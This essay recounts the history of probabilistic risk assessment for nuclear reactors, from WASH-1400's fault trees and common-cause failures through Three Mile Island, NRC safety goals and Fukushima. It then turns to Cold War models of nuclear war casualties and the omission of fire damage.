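An event tree traces what happens next. In a simplified example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a large pipe breaks, and the outcome depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the systems that remove radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment. Each can work or fail, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible paths, but many of these are physically impossible. Without power nothing else works, so the eight paths without power count as one. If the emergency cooling fails, the core melts and the containment will eventually fail, which removes two more paths and leaves seven.

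The probability of each path is the chance of the initiating event multiplied by the chance of each failure that follows, given what has already gone wrong. One of the most important paths at Surry began with a power cut.

| Step | Chance | Running total per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 a year | 1 in 5 |
| The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators fails | 0.00015 | 1 in 33,000 |
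| Grid power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Power returns too late to run the containment's safety systems | 0.5 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Pressure bursts the containment | 0.6 | 1 in 560,000 |

Few of these failures had happened often enough to count. To estimate the chance that a whole safety system would fail, the analysts worked backwards from the failure to its possible causes using fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American missile programme. A reactor's safety systems, for example, need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch them on. Losing either disables the systems, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. If each fails 1 time in 1,000, power fails about 2 times in 1,000. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators and is lost only if both fail,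 so the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure.

The team continued in this way until it reached parts with known failure rates. A typical tree included roughly 300 basic components, plus operator mistakes and equipment out of service for maintenance. Reactors had not run for long enough to supply all the failure rates, so many came from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants. The uncertainty range for a rate often spanned a factor of 10 or 100. The team used a computer to draw values at random from these ranges thousands of times and find out how uncertain the final answer was.

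### From a melted core to deaths

The event trees produced far more accidents than anyone could analyse separately, so the team sorted them into release categories according to how much radioactivity would escape, when and how. The team used nine categories for Surry's type of reactor and five for Peach Bottom's. The power cut in the table belongs to category 2, in which 70% of the core's iodine and 50% of its caesium reach the open air. In category 7, the core melts through the floor of the building, the soil traps most of the radioactivity, and only about 0.002% of the iodine escapes. About two-thirds of the estimated meltdowns at Surry fell into category 7, which is the main reason the study predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody quickly.

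A second model tracked the radioactive cloud. It used weather records from six typical sites and census figures for the 68 sites where the first 100 large reactors were built or planned. It assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate. The team calculated the results of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

The model used a curve to convert radiation doses into deaths. On this curve, a dose of 320 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, kills 1 person in 10,000 within a year, 510 rads kills half of those exposed, and 750 rads kills nearly everyone. Smaller doses can cause cancer decades later. A panel of health advisers recommended assuming that low doses do less harm per rad than high doses do. This roughly halved the low-dose part of the cancer estimate, but another change to the calculation roughly doubled it.

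### One in 20,000

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a meltdown at one or more of them. If nothing improved, the chance of at least one meltdown in 30 years would be about 14%. The consequences of an accident at a single reactor ranged widely.

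| Chance per reactor-year of anything worse | Deaths within about a year | Cancer deaths per year, for about 30 years | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (any core melt) | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | Fewer than 1 | 170 | $0.9 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | $3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | $14 billion |

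The new study's worst case of 3,300 early deaths is almost the same as the 3,400 in WASH-740, which the AEC had wanted to suppress. The new study added a probability of one in a billion for that worst case, and a range of much more likely and much milder accidents.

The study's summary then compared reactors with other dangers. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen once in a million years among 100 reactors, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many Americans. Fires would kill that many once in 200 years, earthquakes once in 50 and hurricanes once in 25. A person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

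These comparisons count only early deaths because, according to a footnote, figures for later deaths from the other hazards were not available. The omission matters much more for reactors than for plane crashes. In the second row of the table, an accident that causes no early deaths causes about 5,000 cancer deaths over 30 years. Averaged over all accidents, the study's figures imply that 100 reactors would cause about 0.003 early deaths and about two later cancer deaths a year, so the comparisons left out more than 99% of the predicted deaths. These additional cancers would be hard to detect among the far larger number that occur anyway.

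The comparisons also set well-documented hazards beside one that nobody had observed, a weakness that critics later attacked. The team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It pointed out that commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without harming the public, which suggested that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. But that record is weak evidence for a figure as low as 1 in 20,000, because even if the true chance of a meltdown were 1 in 2,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

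The estimate was nevertheless much higher than the AEC had expected. One in a million had been the reassuring figure since at least 1950, when the AEC's safety advisers wrote that a probability that low would settle their concerns about its weapons-material reactors. Experts gave the same figure for WASH-740. In May 1973, before he had done much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen himself offered it as the chance of a serious accident, which helped persuade the commissioners to let him continue. His August 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 17,000. According to Wellock, the result surprised even Rasmussen, because most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, while safety rules had focused on large, dramatic accidents.

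### Two pumps and a shared cause

An invented example shows why shared causes matter. A reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire, a flooded room or a technician who leaves both valves shut. These shared causes disable both pumps 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 time in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent and coincide only about 1 time in 12,000, so they add little to the total. Each pump is as reliable as before, but the pair fails roughly ten times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

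Adding more pumps is not much help if the shared cause disables them all.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

With four pumps, an analyst who assumes the pumps fail independently is wrong by a factor of 100,000. The failure rate of each pump is correct, so better data on individual pumps would not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires looking for what the pumps have in common.

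Several supposedly separate safeguards can fail for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. A dispute about emergency shutdown systems had already shown how much such failures could distort an estimate. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the figure "nonsense", and Wellock reports that other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A common defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Rasmussen's team later put the chance of a meltdown caused by a failure to shut down at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for boiling-water reactors, the type that General Electric sold.

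The team looked for dependence between failures at every stage. At Surry, the backup water supply was nearly four times as likely to fail during a power cut as at other times, because some of its pumps then relied on the emergency diesel generators, and two reactors shared one of those generators. Event trees made the search more manageable by reducing about 130,000 conceivable accidents for this type of reactor to 78 that mattered. Of those, 51 involved the failure of only one safety system or component. The analysts then had to check only six pairs of systems for shared causes.

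At Surry, two valves in line separated the high-pressure cooling system from low-pressure pipes that led outside the containment. If one stuck open, nobody would notice, and the second would be the only barrier. The team put the chance of both failing at 4 in a million per reactor-year, and found that this accident dominated the risk of a very large release. Testing each valve every month would cut that chance by a factor of about 20. This finding was useful even if the overall estimate of 1 in 20,000 was wrong.

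The analysts had to guess at the dependence between failures when they could not measure it. They assumed that the strongest earthquake a plant was designed to withstand would disable any given safety system 1 time in 1,000. Two systems would fail together 1 time in a million if they were independent, and 1 time in 1,000 if they always failed together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a value midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, and accepted that it could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way. The choice had little effect on the total because the team also estimated that strong earthquakes were rare at reactor sites, but it could have decided the result if they had been common.

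The analysts had reasoned, without calculating, that a fire was unlikely to cause a large radioactive release because designers kept important cables apart. In March 1975, before they had finished the final report, a fire spread through the electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team then estimated that such fires would cause a meltdown about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the risk from everything else it had analysed. It kept its original judgement because the added risk fell within the margin of error, but warned that an estimate based on one fire might not apply to others.

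## How did a criticised reactor study become the basis of regulation?

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975, it called the work "soundly based and impressive" and repeated the comparisons with everyday risks in its press release. Its regulatory staff, who had moved there from the Atomic Energy Commission, had reviewed the 1974 draft and thought it generally made accidents look too likely.

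Critics outside government thought the opposite. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, published its own 200-page study. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the NRC, was troubled that supporters of nuclear power had cited WASH-1400 in favour of the Price-Anderson liability cap, he told the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report in 1979 (*Nuclear Reactors*). He held hearings in March 1977 and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. Bartel's official history, *WASH-1400* (2016), says the NRC's chairman offered a technical review instead.

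### The Lewis review

The NRC set up a seven-member panel chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The other members were Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven, Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute, William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency, Frank von Hippel of Princeton and Fredrik Zachariasen of Caltech. Some had criticised WASH-1400, some had defended it and some were new to the argument. Lewis reported that the commissioners never tried to influence the panel. But Budnitz took a senior job in the NRC's research office in August 1978, a month before the panel finished.

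The panel supported the method. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) argued that event trees and fault trees are applied logic, so it made no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. But they were difficult to apply to a real plant. A valve can leak as well as open or close, and a fire can be small or large, so neither fits well into a branch marked "works" or "fails".

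The panel could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team might have missed some accidents and had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which would make the true risk higher. But the team had also pushed the estimate up by using cautious regulatory assumptions and giving operators no credit for improvising, as operators had done during the Browns Ferry fire. The panel was certain only that the margin of error was much too narrow, and could not say by how much.

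Rasmussen's team allowed for a factor of five in either direction, which put the yearly chance of a meltdown at each reactor between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the factor were 30, a figure chosen only for illustration, the range would run from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 600,000. Across 100 reactors, that wider range would mean anything from a meltdown every seven years to one every 6,000 years.

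Operating experience could not narrow the range much. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which ruled out only meltdown rates much above 1 in 100 per reactor-year. In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure far below the limit set by operating experience.

The panel therefore recommended using the trees mainly to compare accidents, and to estimate absolute probabilities only where there were enough data. Such comparisons had already been useful. WASH-1400 had found a valve problem at Surry, and operators had dealt with it in the affected reactors.

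Lewis and colleagues were much harsher about the executive summary, the part most people read. It understated both the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. Lewis told the commissioners that it was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that nobody should have attached it to the report as a summary. The panel found that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and that the report was so hard to follow that proper review was nearly impossible. It also complained that serious comments were lost among others that showed no technical expertise, and that part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality" in response.

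### The withdrawal of January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. Its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The statement also supported wider use of PRA.

The instructions to staff were more restrictive. Staff could use the study to compare designs or accidents, but could not base any regulatory decision mainly on its probabilities. Anyone who asked for a copy of WASH-1400 would also receive the Lewis report. The staff also had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study.

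The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told a member of the public who wrote in that it had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400 and had only accepted the Lewis report. Four days after the statement, Gilinsky (1979) told his fellow commissioners in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study* that they urgently needed to explain to the public their basis for issuing licences, and should have done so long before.

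Inside the agency, the rebuke had more effect than the encouragement. Tom Murley, who later ran the office that regulates reactors, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian describes PRA as dead for the next two months.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel went on producing heat, and a maintenance error prevented the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the operators, who misunderstood what was happening, cut back the emergency cooling that would have replaced it. Part of the core melted.

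*The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made mistakes. But it also faulted the operators' poor training and confusing written procedures. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off emergency cooling, but nobody sent out new instructions. Regulators and industry had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive that could survive anything smaller.

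WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major causes of meltdowns. It had also predicted that the containment would hold back most of the radioactivity in many accidents, as it did at Three Mile Island. It had not foreseen the sequence that occurred there, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had studied a reactor from a different manufacturer, with different steam generators, so a full analysis of the Three Mile Island reactor might have found more.

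Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect WASH-1400's findings on small leaks, routine disturbances and human error. Because of the accident, the agency began to take these findings seriously. Official investigations called for more risk assessment, and the research office sponsored new work on earthquakes, fires and human error. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing PRA as important to licensing, new designs and inspection. The industry recovered more slowly. According to E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*, utilities cancelled at least 120 planned reactors because of public anxiety, regulatory pressure and rising costs.

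### Setting a safety goal

The law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. In May 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, urged the NRC to set numerical goals. The President's Commission also wanted the agency to state its safety objectives more clearly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the advisory committee's trial proposal of 1980. The proposal set a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years and limited the risk to individuals and to society. Owners would also have to make further improvements if these cost no more than $1 million for each later cancer death prevented, or $5 million for each early death. The committee gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths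 to the power of 1.2, so one accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

After a trial period that began in 1983, the NRC adopted simpler goals in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of it, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the second allows 1 in 500,000. The 0.1% limit was a judgement, and many in the industry had argued for 1%.

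The 1986 goals did not include the advisory committee's extra weight for large accidents. They limit the risk to an average neighbour, so a reactor near a city can meet them as easily as one in a desert, although an accident near the city could kill many more people. The committee had discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but had not proposed a limit on it, and the goals did not include one either.

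Travers (2001) explains in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the safety goals were not a regulation. They mainly influenced the guidelines that NRC staff use when deciding whether to require changes at existing plants.

### Five plants and a panel of experts

To replace WASH-1400, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a study of five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, which WASH-1400 had also covered. The new study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, went through a much more thorough review than WASH-1400. After extensive comments on the first draft in 1987, the team substantially changed both the analysis and the report. Two panels, one for the NRC and one for the American Nuclear Society, reviewed the second draft, and both recommended publication without major reanalysis. Herbert Kouts, who had served under Lewis, chaired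 the NRC's panel.

The hardest questions concerned what happens after a core melts, such as whether the molten fuel would break through the containment. Experiments could not settle them, so the team used formal expert elicitation. The team chose the questions, recruited specialists and trained them to express their beliefs as probabilities. The specialists heard the evidence, prepared their own analyses and discussed them. Each then gave a separate judgement, with reasons, to an interviewer, and the team averaged the judgements with equal weights.

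This procedure records disagreement without removing it. Suppose three experts put the chance of a containment failure at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The average is 3.7%, almost all of it from the first expert. If half the experts think a failure nearly certain and half think it nearly impossible, the average is about 50%, which none of them believes. It is therefore important to publish the separate judgements as well as the average.

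For accidents that begin with faults inside the plant, the results were far below the safety goals.

| Risk to an average neighbour, per year | NRC goal | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| Later cancer death | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 2.5 billion |

NUREG-1150 analysed fires and earthquakes at only two of its five plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and including them made the estimated chance of a meltdown much higher. If the totals for those two plants applied to all 104 reactors the United States had in 2005, there would be about a 30% chance of core damage somewhere in the country over 20 years. That is roughly 1 in 6,000 per reactor-year, about three times the estimate in WASH-1400. Bartel writes that NUREG-1150 showed plants to be safer than WASH-1400 had, but this comparison depends on leaving out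 fires and earthquakes.

The NRC returned to Surry and Peach Bottom in its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), published in 2012. The agency thought earlier studies had exaggerated the harm by overlooking safety improvements and emergency planning. Using newer computer models, SOARCA found that accidents would develop more slowly and release less radioactivity, and it predicted essentially no early deaths. But it modelled only a few selected accidents, so its results do not give a plant's total risk. It also assumed that 99.5% of people in the emergency zone would evacuate, and it considered only one reactor at a time.

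### From policy to licences

In 1995 the NRC announced that it would increase its use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA would complement the existing rules, which require several layers of protection no matter how small the calculated risk is.

A 1998 guide turned this policy into a procedure for changing a plant's licence. An owner who wants to keep a pump out of service for longer, for example, calculates how much the change would raise the chance of core damage. The NRC will normally consider an increase of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total chance of core damage is below about 1 in 10,000. The owner must also show that enough layers of protection and safety margin remain. Owners can use the calculation to save money as well as to find dangers, and a plant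 with a favourable PRA gets more freedom.

PRA never replaced the older rules. In 2012 an NRC task force proposed a regulatory framework organised around risk, but by 2016 the commission had not acted on it. Risk calculations matter more for new types of reactor, which many of the older rules do not fit. In 2019 Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write rules suitable for any reactor design. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020, applicants compare the frequency of each accident with the radiation dose it would cause, much as the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer had proposed in 1967. TerraPower used this approach in its application to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025.

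In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation cause some cancers. In WASH-1400, almost all the predicted deaths were from cancers that would develop later. Dropping the assumption could therefore lower a reactor's calculated risk without any change to the reactor.

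### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have destroyed or badly damaged the cores of large commercial reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000. Including partial melts at some early or unusual reactors would raise the count.

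WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 implies one accident over the same period. The table gives the chance of at least three accidents at that rate and at both ends of the range Rasmussen's team thought plausible.

| Assumed chance per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 5 | 88% |

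The record suggests that the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but does not rule it out. With three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. The study was about American reactors, whereas Chernobyl had a very different design and no comparable containment building. The United States has had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one would be 22%, so the American record fits the estimate reasonably well.

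All these calculations assume a constant rate, although engineers modify plants after every accident. Pearls and Irritations' *The risks of nuclear power* quotes Daniel Ford, a historian and journalist, who recalls writing in 1982 that another major accident was due in about three years. Chernobyl followed in four, close to his forecast. But the forecast implied a major accident about every six years after Three Mile Island. At that rate, there was a less than 2% chance of going 25 years without one, as happened between Chernobyl and Fukushima.

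The record is even less informative about modern designs. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of melting down per year, there would be one meltdown every 250 years on average, which is too rare for anyone to confirm the figure by waiting.

### Fukushima and shared hazards

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started as designed. The tsunami that followed was about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the plant was designed for, and flooded generators and electrical equipment. The three reactors that had been operating lost their cooling and melted down. One air-cooled generator survived and powered two other reactors, which were already shut down.

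If each of the three reactors had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down per year, the chance of all three doing so in the same year would be 1 in 8 trillion. If instead a flood large enough to disable all three comes once in 1,000 years and leads to meltdowns half the time, the chance is 1 in 2,000. The reactors also endangered each other, because an explosion at one damaged the cables and hoses that workers had laid to save a neighbouring reactor.

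A PRA that covers one reactor at a time will miss this danger, and including floods helps only if their estimated frequency is sound. In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for further study instead of building higher defences.

The NRC had better reason to expect what happened inside the buildings at Fukushima. Peach Bottom has the same general type of containment as the reactors that melted down there, and the figures in NUREG-1150 imply that Peach Bottom's containment would fail in more than 80% of core melts, compared with 8% at Surry.

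In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool every reactor on a site after a total loss of power. It considered the equipment necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh the costs against the calculated benefits, as it usually would. Fukushima also exposed a gap in the safety goals. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and a goal that counts only radiation deaths gives almost no weight to their displacement.

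### Reassurance or repairs?

Henry Kendall, a physicist who co-founded the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in 1979 that the AEC had badly needed a report saying reactors were safe, "and that's what they got". He did not accuse Rasmussen of dishonesty. Udall also thought the study conscientious, but believed it had tried to quantify things nobody could quantify.

Later events give this argument some support. In 1981 the industry began a study of severe accidents, which concluded that the risks were much smaller than earlier estimates and well within the NRC's proposed goals. According to Bartel, the industry did the study to prevent new rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) also objected that plant risk assessments assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. If so, a plant can appear to meet a goal because the analyst was too optimistic about its staff.

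John Taylor, a Westinghouse executive, replied to Kendall that reactor safety had never depended on Rasmussen's numbers. He said engineers designed plants to detailed standards with several levels of backup, and had not relaxed those standards after WASH-1400 came out. He thought the method should be used to set priorities and learn from small incidents. Lewis largely agreed about its use, and said his review meant that people were less sure how safe reactors were, not that reactors were less safe.

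PRA is easier to defend when it is used to find weak points, but a regulator still has to act on them. In 1975, WASH-1400 identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important route to a meltdown, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

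## Did models of nuclear war change nuclear policy?

The government published the reactor studies, so outside critics could attack them, but the first official American models of nuclear war were so secret that historians learned of them only in the 1980s and 1990s. These models assumed that a war had started and estimated how many people would die.

### A war a year

President Eisenhower's National Security Council set up its Net Evaluation Subcommittee in 1955 to estimate what a war with the Soviet Union would do to each side's people, forces and industry. Its members were mainly top military and CIA officials, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. For each report, the subcommittee assumed a war a few years ahead, with a set number of weapons and a list of targets for each side, and calculated the damage. A predecessor had described its damage figures in 1953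 as "approximations, valid under one set of conditions", in a report reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954*. The same caution applies to the later estimates, which come from declassified summaries in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

| Report | American deaths | Verdict |
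|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 46 to 85 million | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | 50 million | "Balance of strength" with the United States |
| 1959 | 60 million within a year | Soviet Union suffers more |
| 1961 | 48 to 71 million | Destruction too vast to assess accurately |
| 1962 | Millions | Balance favours the United States |
| 1963 | "High casualties" | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

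In the 1957 report, the lower figure applied if American air defences were on high alert when the bombers arrived. In the 1958 report's scenario, 553 Soviet weapons exploded in the United States. American forces responded by attacking every Soviet-bloc city of more than 25,000 people, and within 30 days 196 million of the bloc's 952 million people were dead.

Eisenhower thought this was about the right amount of destruction. He told his advisers it would be wrong to demand "100 per cent pulverization" of the Soviet Union, because there was a limit to what human beings could endure. He asked which targets would best deter an attack, and the subcommittee's staff proposed an "optimum mix" of military sites, cities and industry. Their recommendation became the basis of the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the comprehensive American plan for nuclear war, which Eisenhower approved in late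 1960.

This is the clearest case of the subcommittee's work changing policy, though the result was not quite what Eisenhower had wanted. The staff called for a 90% chance of achieving the required damage at each target, and the planners adopted that figure or a higher one. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and some Army and Navy leaders thought this excessive. Few people could have objected earlier, because the targeting study was so secret that even the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, a regular member of the subcommittee, took no part in it.

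President Kennedy heard his first briefing in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It may have been after this briefing that he said to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." The 1963 report had more effect on his thinking. It found that the United States would suffer terribly even if it struck first, and Kennedy concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached a "nuclear stalemate" in which striking first no longer gave an advantage. The American war plan still included an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack.

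In 1964 the subcommittee reported on a possible crisis in Western Europe, and implied that defending the region without nuclear weapons would be harder and more expensive than Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had suggested. James Goodby, who worked on the report, recalled that McNamara became "visibly angry" at the briefing. The next day McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee, arguing that Pentagon offices already did its work better, and President Johnson agreed.

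### Why planners left out fire

The 1958 report mentioned "widespread fires" that burned out 169,000 square miles, 5.7% of the United States. This is one of the few explicit references to mass fires in the summaries. Officials knew that nuclear weapons start fires. In 1959 David Beckler, executive director of Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, listed fire among the main causes of casualties, according to the National Security Archive. But for half a century nuclear strike planners calculated damage from blast alone.

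Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher, tried to explain this in *Whole World on Fire*. A firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage", according to a passage quoted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. Area grows with the square of distance, so fire would destroy 4 to 25 times as much ground as blast. Atomic Archive's review of the book (2005) describes Eden's main example, in which a 300-kiloton weapon over the Pentagon sets 45 to 60 square miles on fire.

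As an invented example, suppose that a nuclear weapon's blast destroys everything within one mile and its fire destroys everything within two. One weapon then destroys about 3 square miles by blast, or about 12.5 by fire. To destroy 50 square miles, a planner who counts only blast damage would order 16 weapons, while one who also counts fire damage would order 4. If the 16 weapons were used, they would burn a much larger area than the first planner predicted. Eden concluded that the United States had bought far more warheads than it needed for its targets and had underestimated the damage they would do.

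Planners left out fire damage because it depends on the weather and on how buildings are made, so it is harder to predict than blast damage, and a planner who must be sure of destroying a target will not rely on it. The omission is cautious when judging whether a target will be destroyed, but anyone who used the same damage figures to estimate deaths would get too low a number.

That explains why planners did not rely on fire at first, but not why nobody learned to predict it better over the following decades. Eden (2003) argues that well-funded, highly professional organisations concentrate on what they already do well and exclude the rest, until their assumptions seem to confirm themselves. An agency with good data on blast will fund more work on blast, which makes fire look even less predictable by comparison. In a review of Eden's book, Cunningham (2005) quotes the physicist Theodore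 Postol on the weapons tests of the early 1950s, in which buildings burned down while the scientists worried about details as small as a nail.

A weapons-effects specialist who reviewed Eden's book in Physics Today complained that Eden had "discovered" something people in the field had long known, and had mistaken it for a conspiracy. The specialists probably did know, but Eden's organisational explanation does not require a conspiracy. Experts can understand an effect that the official damage calculations leave out. Eden found that war planners came close to including fire in those calculations in the early 1990s but did not do so.

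### A public estimate

In the mid-1970s the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, to check the Defense Department's surprisingly low estimates of deaths in a limited nuclear war. The Office found some of the assumptions unreasonable, and the department revised its figures, as Physics Today reported in 1979. The secrecy of earlier studies had made it almost impossible for an outside check to change an official estimate, as this one did within a few years.

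The committee then asked for a broader study as background for its debate on SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear arms. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) considered four sizes of attack, one on a single city (Detroit or Leningrad) and three that covered whole countries. Its estimates for the single city ran from 220,000 to 2.5 million deaths, depending on the weapons, the weather and the time of day.

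| Targets | American deaths | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Oil refineries, with 10 missiles | About 5 million | About 1 million |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 1 to 20 million | 1 to more than 10 million |
| A wide range of military and economic targets | 70 to 160 million (35% to 77% of the population) | 20% to 40% of the population |

The figures for the two larger attacks came from earlier calculations by government agencies. Their ranges are wide mainly because the agencies made different assumptions about where people would be and how well they could shelter from fallout. By setting the results side by side, the Office showed how much a precise-looking estimate depended on these assumptions.

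All these figures count only deaths in the first 30 days. The Office thought that the effects it could not calculate, such as hunger, disease and economic collapse, were at least as important. It commissioned a short story about survivors in Charlottesville, Virginia, to convey some of these effects. It also suggested that the uncertainty helped to deter war, since no government could confidently predict the results of even a limited attack.

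The Senate never voted on SALT II, so it is impossible to judge how the study would have influenced the vote. Congress stopped funding the Office in 1995, and it closed. Congress has turned to the National Academies for its more recent nuclear studies. The Defense and Energy Departments hold the contracts, so Congress now gets its outside advice through the departments whose weapons and plans are being studied.

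### From burning cities to failed harvests

In the early 1980s scientists realised that leaving out fire might matter far beyond the target. They proposed the hypothesis of nuclear winter, which depends on a chain of steps. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out what researchers know about each step.

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites buildings, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking them. If there is enough to burn and the weather is favourable, separate fires merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. The amount of soot that rises high enough to affect the climate is the product of five quantities: the area burned, the fuel in each square kilometre, the share of the fuel that burns, the soot from each tonne of burnt fuel, and the share of that soot that reaches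 the necessary height. If the estimate of each quantity were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 32.

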